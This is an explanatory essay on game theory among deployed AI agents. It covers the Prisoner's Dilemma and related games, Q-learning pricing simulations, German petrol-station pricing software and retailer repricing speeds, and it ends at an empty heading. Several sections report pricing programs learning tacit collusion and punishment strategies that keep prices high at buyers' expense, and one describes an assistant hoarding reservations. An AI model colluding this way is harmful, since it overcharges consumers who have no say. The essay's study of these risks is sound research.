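# Which Classic Games Deployed AI Agents Play With One Another

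## The standard games and how a real interaction is matched to one

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, it applies when each party's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, a person choosing which bridge to take across a river is in a game if an armed pursuer is choosing which bridge to watch. If the only danger is falling rocks, the person just has to weigh the odds, because the rocks do not respond to the choice.

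AI agents now play games like these with one another every day. An agent here is a program that chooses actions for an owner (its principal) without asking for approval of each step. This includes both a one-line pricing rule and a language model with a browser and a payment card. Many agents are deployed, meaning that real money, goods or systems depend on what they do. They set prices, bid for advertising space, trade shares, haggle over purchases and share servers.

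In a simple example, two shops sell the same running shoe on the same page of an online marketplace. Each uses a repricing program that reads the rival's price and adjusts the shop's own. The shoe costs each shop $50, ten buyers come each day, and each program picks either $56 or $54. Every buyer takes the cheaper offer, and if the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly. The table gives each shop's daily profit in dollars, which we can use to identify the game. The profit of the shop that chooses the row comes first.

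| | Rival charges $56 | Rival charges $54 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $56 | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Charge $54 | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

The shops are the players, the two prices are their actions, and the profits are their payoffs. A payoff is whatever an outcome is worth to a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both shops charge $56, either can earn $10 more by dropping to $54. Once both charge $54, neither gains by going back up, because it would sell nothing, so this is the Nash equilibrium. Each shop then earns $20, although both would prefer the $30 they would earn if both charged $56. An actual repricing program can choose from far more than two prices, and by the same reasoning the shops undercut each other in small steps until doing so is no longer profitable, close to the cost of the shoe. The price at the Nash equilibrium of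 this one-round game is called the competitive price.

### Five games in numbers

The shoe table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines the game by four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the shoe table's payoffs fit, with 40 > 30 > 20 > 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. For the two shops, "cooperating" means keeping the price up, so their customers pay more.

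If R rises above T, a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but neither hunter can be sure what the other will do. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other hunter does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3, so a hunter should choose stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to choose it too. Two firms' agents face this game when each could switch to a new payment protocol that is better than the old one only if both switch.

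Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other.

| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hold | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each player wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome is that neither does. In two of the equilibria, one player yields and the other holds, and the payoff table doesn't determine which of the two they reach. In a third, each player decides by tossing a coin, so they crash a quarter of the time. Two self-driving cars whose lanes merge are in roughly this position.

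In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to end up in the same place but disagree about where. For example, two companies' scheduling agents may each prefer a meeting during their own office hours, but having no meeting is the worst result for both.

| | Other picks morning | Other picks evening |
|---|---|---|
| Pick morning | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Pick evening | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the agents play the mixed-strategy equilibrium without consulting each other, each picks its own favourite three times in five. They then choose different options 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get if both settled on the other's favourite.

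Pure coordination removes even the disagreement. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game, unlike in these five, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate.

### What repetition changes

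In the first recorded trial of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in early 1950, the RAND Corporation mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that this was no evidence about a single round, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game.

In a repeated game a player can punish today's defection tomorrow. Suppose each shop follows a plan that game theorists call grim trigger: charge $56 until the rival undercuts, then charge $54 for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next round relative to this one. A shop that keeps to the high price earns

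R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A shop that undercuts earns T once and P ever after:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the price up is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls this bound the critical discount factor. For the shoes it is (40 − 30) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. If both shops value tomorrow's profit at more than half of today's, their selfish programs can hold the price at $56 without any agreement or message. Economists call this tacit collusion, as distinct from a cartel, in which sellers explicitly agree on prices.

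Impatience is hardly ever what stops programs from cooperating. At 5% annual interest, a shop that reprices once a day has a δ of about 0.9999. But δ can also stand for the probability of another round, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this meaning matters more for agents. There may be no next round because stock runs out, a principal switches software, or a buyer's assistant never returns to the same seller. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know in advance which round is last. Both defect in that round, so neither has anything to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't behave this way in long games of fixed length, at least until the last few rounds.

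When δ is above the bound, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two shops that always charge $54 are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. The choice between the two plans is itself a game. With δ at 0.6, the average profit per round, weighted by δ, is as follows.

| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always charges $54 |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | 30, 30 | 12, 28 |
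| Always charge $54 | 28, 12 | 20, 20 |

Repetition has turned the game into a Stag Hunt. A shop no longer gains by undercutting a rival that is willing to keep the price high, but it still loses if it tries the high price and its rival does not. At this δ, a shop should try the high price only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. At a δ of 0.9, it needs to be only more than 20% sure.

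Human players respond to that difference. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them repeated with a known chance of another round. It estimated how often players would cooperate in the opening round under one set of payoffs, for which the critical discount factor is one third. Among players in their fifteenth repeated game, the estimate is 20% when the chance of another round is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895. So even at 0.5, which is above the critical discount factor, half of the experienced players open with a defection. Among beginners, the estimates for the same three chances range only from 49% to 62%, which suggests that players need practice before the prospect of another round makes much difference. These were people, mostly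 playing for modest sums. A program may need more practice than they did, or none if its designer has written the plan in.

### Five questions to ask of any interaction

Finding the game in a real interaction comes down to five questions.

1. How do the payoffs rank?
2. Is the game repeated?
3. Who moves first, or faster?
4. What can each side observe?
5. Can the players talk, or bind themselves?

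The ranking of the payoffs matters most, and a small commercial detail can change it. Suppose some of the shoe buyers are loyal, so that a shop that undercuts alone sells seven pairs instead of ten and its rival still sells three. The undercutter now earns $28 and the rival $18. Because $28 is less than the $30 each shop earns when both keep prices high, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, even in a single round without punishment. Classifying a market therefore requires knowing how buyers respond to a price gap.

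Whether a game repeats often depends more on the product than on the software. If two shops use AI agents to sell off their last pairs of a shoe on the same afternoon, the agents are playing a one-round game. This is true even if the same agents will later compete over other shoes, unless they keep track of each other across products.

The effect of the order of play depends on the game. When one player commits first and the other responds, the result is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. In the Stag Hunt, this solves the coordination problem, because the second hunter sees the first go after the stag and does best by joining. In Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes, the leader takes the larger share, 4 against 1 and 3 against 2 respectively, so the faster player earns more. Moving in turn doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. David Hume described this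 case in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests.

Punishment depends on somebody noticing the offence. On a product page the rival's price is public, but in a private negotiation it is not, and a seller who sees only its own sales cannot tell a secret discount from a slow day. Delay alone raises the bar. If the rival needs n rounds to notice and respond, the undercutter collects T for n rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

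δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the shoe example, a lag of two rounds raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.71, and a lag of ten raises it to 0.93. Software that watches prices continuously shortens the lag and so lowers the required δ, which is one reason economists worry about it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that communication solves pure coordination problems, because one agent can announce what it will do, the others can follow, and nobody has a reason to lie. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise does not help, because the player who made it still does better by breaking it. A binding commitment can change the outcome. Suppose one shop publishes code that copies whatever price the other sets, in time for the same day's buyers. The other shop then chooses between $30 for both and $20 for both, and it will choose $30.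 People find such commitments hard to make credible, but a program is already a rule, and another program can sometimes read it. The philosopher Peter Danielson therefore treated conditional strategies of this kind as designs for agents rather than as intentions that a player may later drop.

Binding payments can also change the game. If the scheduling agent that gets its preferred hour pays the other 0.5, the payoffs of 3 and 2 become 2.5 each, and the Battle of the Sexes becomes a pure coordination game. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for two travel assistants that want the same accommodation on the same date. One gives way and the other compensates it in a currency for agents. The agent that gave way can then spend the money on a request its user cares about more. The design would still need to give agents a reason to report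 honestly how much their users want the room.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether anyone else wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal, or nearly the same, fail to reach an outcome they would all prefer. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us do not want.

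Miscoordination is the only kind of failure to expect in a pure coordination game. To show how severe it can be, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a very old language model now, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, the rule given for India in their training data. In simulated traffic, the two together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers built the clash in, so the figures are little evidence of how often such clashes will arise, but each model was following a rule that was sound on its own. The Stag Hunt also belongs mostly under miscoordination. The Battle of the Sexes falls between miscoordination and conflict, since the players may fail to coordinate because they cannot communicate or because neither will give way.

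Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma can lead to conflict. The same work gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. Each diner gains from having such an assistant, but once everybody has one, nobody can get a table.

Collusion also arises from the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually the repeated one, but the payoff table can mislead because it leaves out the buyers. By the shops' own payoffs, two prices of $54 are a failure to cooperate and two prices of $56 are a success, yet the buyers pay $20 a day more when both shops charge $56. Judging whether an outcome is good or bad therefore requires checking who is missing from the table. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

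### Whose payoffs, and what evidence

All of this assumes that a player's choices serve its payoffs. An agent acts on the objective or rule it was given, which may poorly reflect what its principal wants. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes the best-known case. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had listed new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two numbers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, $135 becomes $23.7 million in just over seven weeks. On the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23.

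No payoff table for the two sellers predicts this, since neither could sell anything at such prices. Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, which would require a higher price. The sellers chose their rules, perhaps without considering each other, and the programs carried them out. When the rules are fixed, therefore, the game worth analysing is often the one between principals over which rule to install. A program that learns from its own profits is closer to being a player itself, but only with respect to the profits it is programmed to count.

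The fly book's price history is a record of deployed systems, which is the strongest evidence of what agents do to one another. But in such records outsiders see the prices and seldom the code, costs or instructions behind them. Eisen could work out both sellers' multipliers because the pricing rules were so simple, but he still had to guess at bordeebook's reasons.

Experiments with real stakes come next. Players keep what they earn, and the experimenter controls the payoffs and the chance of another round, as in the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled. However, the sums are small, and most of these experiments involve only people, not AI agents.

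Simulations, in which nobody gains or loses anything, are the weakest grade of evidence and the most plentiful. One reason is that researchers started before there was much to observe. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work by Hammond and colleagues, said that most of the dynamics described in that work had not yet emerged. Simulations are easy to repeat, and researchers can inspect every part of them. But because the experimenter sets the payoffs, a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma can show how a program plays that game, but not whether two deployed programs are in one.

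## Sellers whose programs learn to keep prices high

The two shoe shops sold exactly the same thing, so the dearer shop sold nothing. Most competing products differ a little, in brand or location or delivery time, and a price gap then moves only some of the buyers. Economists often describe such markets with logit demand, a formula that divides buyers between the sellers and the option of buying nothing. With two products of equal quality, the first seller's share of the buyers is

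q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of each product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes, like the shoes. If each unit costs c, the first seller's profit per potential buyer is (p₁ − c)q₁.

In the standard example, a is 2, c is 1, μ is 0.25 and a₀ is 0. At the competitive price, about 1.47, each seller serves 47% of the buyers and earns 0.22. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93. Then 27% of buyers would buy nothing, up from 6%, but each product would earn 0.34. The table gives the profits when each seller can choose only between these two prices.

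| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and sellers who meet every day play it repeatedly. Under grim trigger, the high price holds if the discount factor δ is at least

(0.3679 − 0.3375) / (0.3679 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.21.

That figure is too low, because dropping all the way to 1.47 is a clumsy way to undercut. A seller facing a rival at 1.93 does best at about 1.66, where it serves 62% of the buyers at a better margin and earns 0.41. The threshold then becomes

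(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Sellers that reprice daily are easily patient enough to sustain the high price, so the open question is whether programs that start with no information about the market will learn to charge it.

### How Q-learning works

Most research on this question uses Q-learning, a 1989 method in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) applied it to the market above in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each seller's program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, defined by the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last period, and each column is a price the program can charge now. With 15 possible prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit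 from charging that price in that situation and pricing as well as possible afterwards.

In every period, each program goes through four steps.

1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest estimate in that row or, with probability ε, a price at random.
3. It records its profit π and the rival's new price, which together with its own determines the next row.
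4. It updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (π + δ × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how far one period's experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 5.00. If the program earns 0.34 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.00, the cell changes to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.16.

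The last term lets the program learn from punishment. If cutting the price regularly leads to a row where the rival's price and all the estimates are low, the estimate for cutting the price falls. The program doesn't need a concept of a rival to learn this, and nobody gives it the demand formula.

At the start ε is 1, so the program sets prices entirely at random. The randomness then fades at a rate the experimenter chooses. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a single program's table converges to the right values in an unchanging environment. There is no such guarantee for two programs, because each is learning about a rival that is still changing.

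### What the simulated sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and fading speed, and ran each one 1,000 times. They measured the result on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the joint-monopoly profit. The programs averaged between 70% and 90% across the grid. In the setting they examined most closely, the average was 85%, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period instead of the competitive 0.22. The two sellers charged the same constant price in only 28% of runs. In another 37% their prices were constant but unequal, and in the rest they moved in cycles. With three or four sellers, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

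Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and after a limited period of low prices, both sellers gradually raised their prices back up. This response is more forgiving than grim trigger, in which a single price cut ends cooperation permanently.

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) studied sellers that take turns, each responding to the price the other has already set. With only a few possible prices, the programs settled into collusive equilibria. With more possible prices, they tended towards cycles in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one sharply raised its price, and the average price was still above the competitive level. The programs in both studies were simple, and the same question has since come up with language models that set prices.

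### Collusion or failed learning

A high price does not prove that a program has learned a strategy, since it may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues themselves cite a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs chose how much to produce. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than the others, although they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. The cause of high prices matters for how long they would last in a real market, because an owner has a reason to replace a program that misses easy profits but not one that already plays its best reply.

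Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their programs also priced high when only competition made sense. Without a memory of past prices, the programs stayed close to the competitive outcome. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, just under the threshold of 0.39, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Up to 12 points of that 16% could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. At still lower values of δ the gain rose slightly again, which theory does not predict. The researchers also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In half of the runs both programs were playing exactly that reply, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. This is good evidence that the high prices were not a mistake, but weaker evidence about the punishments, which were seldom best replies in every situation that could arise.

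Later work found that the result depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had each program also update its estimates for prices it did not charge. Prices then fell quickly to the competitive level, according to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026). In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs in that study explored mechanically instead of at random, and that random exploration does produce real collusive strategies. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), cites work by Abada and co-authors in which enough random exploration eliminated collusion.

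Kasberger and colleagues could examine the learned strategies more closely because their programs played a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where a strategy that depends only on the last round can be written in one line. Many programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. If one of two such programs defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Playing this strategy against itself is an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Other programs learned a flawed rule, cooperating only after both players had defected. Two programs with that rule alternate endlessly between cooperation and defection, and an alert opponent could exploit either of them.

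When the programs explored much more, the sound strategy became more common and the exploitable one rarer, at least where the rewards for cooperation were high. Where the rewards were low, more exploration pushed the programs towards constant defection. So some of the high prices in this literature result from failed learning. The share depends on how thoroughly the programs explored and how rewarding cooperation was.

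### Slow learners and identical rivals

At the middle of the grid, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If a shop repriced every minute, that would take about 20 months. Bichler and colleagues note that by 2018 the average product on Amazon reportedly changed price every ten minutes, and at that pace it would take 16 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of these simulations, concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor δ of 0.95 per period, a firm values profit a hundred periods away at less than 1% of the same profit today.

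Calvano and colleagues conceded that the timescale was an open issue, but added that prices start to rise much earlier. Werner (2025) gives a stronger reply in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, arguing that a firm would be unlikely to use an untrained program on its customers. It would first train the program against copies in a simulated market, as developers did with programs that play Go, and then deploy the finished strategy.

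A deployed program can keep prices high only if the strategy it learned in training still works in the market where it is used. Eschenbaum and co-authors, cited by Bichler and colleagues, found that collusion broke down when programs left the market they had trained in. Werner found a related problem in markets with three sellers. About half of the best programs had learned punishments lasting more than one round, and 81% of those patterns appeared only once, because they fitted the particular rivals the program had trained with. In markets with two sellers, however, all of the hundred best programs had learned the same simple rule, win-stay, lose-shift. A firm that tests its program against varied opponents before using it would probably end up with a similar rule.

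*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated rivals are all committed to the same algorithm and start learning at the same time. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion persisted when sellers had different costs and demand, but those sellers still learned in the same way. Real sellers' pricing methods vary more, and simulations cannot show how much this matters. Werner cites a count by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27% of third-party repricing tools were claimed to be self-learning, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread.

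### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations come close to the textbook game, since they sell a nearly identical product and their rivals stay where they are. In Germany every station's price is also public, so a rival's program can detect a cut almost at once. Pricing software that its vendors describe as AI became widely available there in 2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, uses neural networks that train on past sales and competitors' prices and keep adjusting as new sales come in. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to the stations' margins.

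They did not know which stations had bought such software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. For each station, they tracked how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the crude oil price and to local weather. They then found the week in which each of these four measures shifted most sharply. If at least two of the shifts fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the shifts fell in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with when the software became available.

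Comparing adopters with everyone else would still mislead, because a well-managed station might both adopt early and earn more. The researchers instead used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. A high share suggests that headquarters supported it, and that decision should depend little on conditions at any one station. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report in a summary of the accepted paper that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% when measured this way.

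In the published results, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Clark and Ershov describe this a little more cautiously, as a much stronger effect where there was competition than where there was none. If better software had raised margins without collusion, for example by predicting demand more accurately, it should have helped stations with no local competitor just as much.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software, by almost 40% relative to markets where none had. (The 28% for two-station markets that Bichler and colleagues quote comes from a 2020 draft by Assad and the same co-authors, before they revised their method.) If the only cause were that some stations had become faster than others (see the next section), margins should have risen most where just one of two stations had adopted the software.

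In another draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. This delay is a further clue that the programs learned to collude, since learning takes time, whereas a program that simply competes badly would presumably raise margins from its first day. The delay was still far shorter than the slowest simulations would suggest, perhaps because the software had trained on historical data.

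Where all stations had adopted, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles punishment, but it is weaker evidence than the margins because the researchers had identified adopters partly by their faster response to competitors.

This study is the best evidence so far that deployed pricing programs soften competition, and tacit collusion explains the whole pattern better than any single alternative. But nobody outside the companies saw the software, so the researchers could only infer from prices whether it had learned a punishment strategy. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same product, which could keep prices high in a different way. They stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms.

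### Programs compared with people

People also collude tacitly, so programs are a new problem only if they do so more often or more successfully. Werner put people and programs in the same market. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers take the cheapest offer as long as it is no more than 4. The competitive price is 1 and the joint-monopoly price is 4. After each round there is a 95% chance of another.

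| Average price | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Trained programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two programs came close to a perfect cartel without exchanging messages, and in 81.4% of the runs they learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. Adding a third seller hurt the programs more than the people. With two sellers, sharing the market at a price of 4 earns each of them 120 a round, undercutting at 3 earns 180, and competing at 1 earns 30. The critical discount factor, which is the lowest weight on the next round's profit that can sustain sharing, is therefore 0.4. With three sellers, the corresponding profits are 80, 180 and 20, and the critical factor is 0.63.

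Kasberger and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their Prisoner's Dilemmas. They compared people with Q-learners in twelve versions of the game, which combined three rewards for cooperation with four discount factors. People cooperated more in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version, with a critical discount factor of 0.4 and an actual one of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners less than 1%.

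Programs seem to collude more than people when the game strongly favours cooperation and the training has been long, which would reconcile the two results. People cooperate to some extent even when cooperation is unlikely to pay off. When Kasberger and colleagues let their programs explore fifty times as much, the programs overtook people in the versions with a δ of 0.95 and the two higher rewards, though only by two to four percentage points. Werner's game also has a δ of 0.95. The randomness in the programs Werner selected for two-seller markets faded about 400 times more slowly than in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, so Werner's programs had far longer to explore.

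Many real markets will contain both people and programs. Werner let people compete with a finished program that played win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged the same price in the last round, either 4 or 1, and otherwise it charged 1. The average price with one person and one program was 2.61, close to the 2.48 that two people averaged over all their games. This agrees with the German finding that little changed when only one of two stations adopted a program.

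With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive. The price averaged 1.32 with two people and a program, against 1.86 with three people, although there were only seven independent groups of each kind. The program's rule partly explains this. A person facing two such programs can charge 3 whenever the programs return to 4, take the whole market, and then charge 1 in the next round. This earns 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, compared with 80 from cooperating. Against one program in a two-seller market, the same strategy averages 105, less than the 120 from cooperating. Two people facing one program also have to coordinate with each other, and most groups never did.

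### Whether people hand over the price

The researcher decided who would use a program in these experiments, but outside the laboratory the principal makes that choice, which is also a game. Suppose each of two sellers either lets Werner's program set its price or always charges 1. The average profits per round in the two-seller market are as follows.

| | Rival delegates | Rival always charges 1 |
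|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 120, 120 | 15, 45 |
| Always charge 1 | 45, 15 | 30, 30 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which delegating is the better choice even if the rival is unlikely to delegate, as long as the chance that it does is above one in six.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, offered that same program to laboratory participants, who played five repeated games for money. They told the participants how well the program had done in the past and let them practise against it. One group could let the program set their prices for a whole game, a second could adopt it as an adviser and override it in any round, and a third had no program.

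Between 45% and 86% of people adopted the program, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. But adoption fell with experience, and so did the program's effect on prices. In the first game, prices averaged about 3.2 where people could delegate fully and 2.5 where no program was offered. By the fifth game, prices were higher where people had no program (3.1) than where they could delegate fully (2.7) or get advice (2.2).

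Whenever both sellers fully delegated pricing to a program, the price stayed at 4. After the first game, however, both delegated in only about a quarter of pairs, and only one did in about half of pairs. When the program only gave advice, both sellers usually adopted it, but they kept overriding it to undercut each other. They tended to follow the program when it then recommended punishment, but often didn't follow its advice to raise the price again. People without a program had meanwhile learned to cooperate by themselves.

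So access to a colluding program raises prices only if people let it run without intervening. The participants played for an average of about €19, and a firm with years of sales data might judge the program more patiently. Clark and Ershov report that software developers in the petrol trade say a large majority of their customers leave the programs alone.

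## Sellers that react at different speeds

Most of the programs described so far set their prices at the same time as their rivals, and high prices lasted because the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Real sellers change their prices on different schedules, and that difference alone can raise prices.

Suppose one shop's software can change its prices every hour, while its rival's software can change prices only once a week. The hourly shop can respond to the weekly shop's new price within an hour, and the weekly shop can't change that price again until the next week. The weekly shop therefore has to work out which price will earn the most after its rival responds. This is a leader-follower game, in which the slow seller leads and the fast seller follows.

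Say that neither shop has any costs, and that each sells 10 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop's profit is p(10 − 2p + r), which is highest when

p = 2.5 + r/4.

If the shops choose at the same time, each price must be the best reply to the other, which happens only when both charge 3.33. A shop that sets its price p first can substitute the follower's reply, 2.5 + p/4, into the formula for its own sales, which gives 10 − 2p + (2.5 + p/4) = 12.5 − 1.75p. Its profit peaks at a price of 3.57, and the follower then charges 3.39.

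| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Slow seller leads | 3.57 | 3.39 | 22.3 | 23.0 |

Both prices rise, and both sellers gain at their customers' expense. At a price of 3.33, the slow seller's profit is at its peak, so a small price increase costs it almost nothing. The fast seller then raises its price too, which sends some buyers back to the slow seller. The fast seller gains more because it can undercut a rival that now charges more.

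None of this needs collusion. Each shop charges what earns it most that week, and the prices would be the same if both knew they would never meet again. But the slow seller has to be stuck with its price. With the rival at 3.39, it would rather charge 3.35, but if it could drop to that at once, the rival would respond and both prices would fall back to 3.33.

Choosing a speed is also a game. If two equally fast (or equally slow) shops end up at the simultaneous prices, the profits are as follows.

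| | Rival is fast | Rival is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Be fast | 22.2, 22.2 | 23.0, 22.3 |
| Be slow | 22.3, 23.0 | 22.2, 22.2 |

This is a Battle of the Sexes with the labels switched, because both shops want their speeds to differ but each would rather be the fast one. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019, revised 2021) proves more generally that when sellers can choose how often to reprice, they settle on different frequencies, and the faster one has the lower price and the higher profit.

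### Allergy drugs at five retailers

To see whether real sellers differ this much, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. The data run from April 2018 to October 2019 and contain 3.6 million prices. The researchers labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which.

| Retailer | When its prices change | Average price compared with A, same product |
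|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | – |
| B | Any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily, 3 to 6 a.m. | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also responded to the slow ones. Retailer D could change any price on a Sunday but left most unchanged, so the researchers compared weeks when it changed a product's price with weeks when it did not. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. If a common shock such as a rise in wholesale costs had caused this, the fast retailers would probably have changed their prices first, but they did not.

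Their responses took up to two or three days, which weakens the slow seller's lead. In the example above, if the fast shop needs three days of each week to respond, the slow shop's best price falls from 3.57 to 3.47.

The prices are ordered as the theory predicts, but the gaps are much larger than the 5% in the example, and speed may not explain all of them. A chain whose customers pay more for convenience could have both high prices and little reason to buy faster software. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to their data and estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. That estimate depends on the model, since nobody has observed these retailers with equal technology.

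### Two rules that respond to each other

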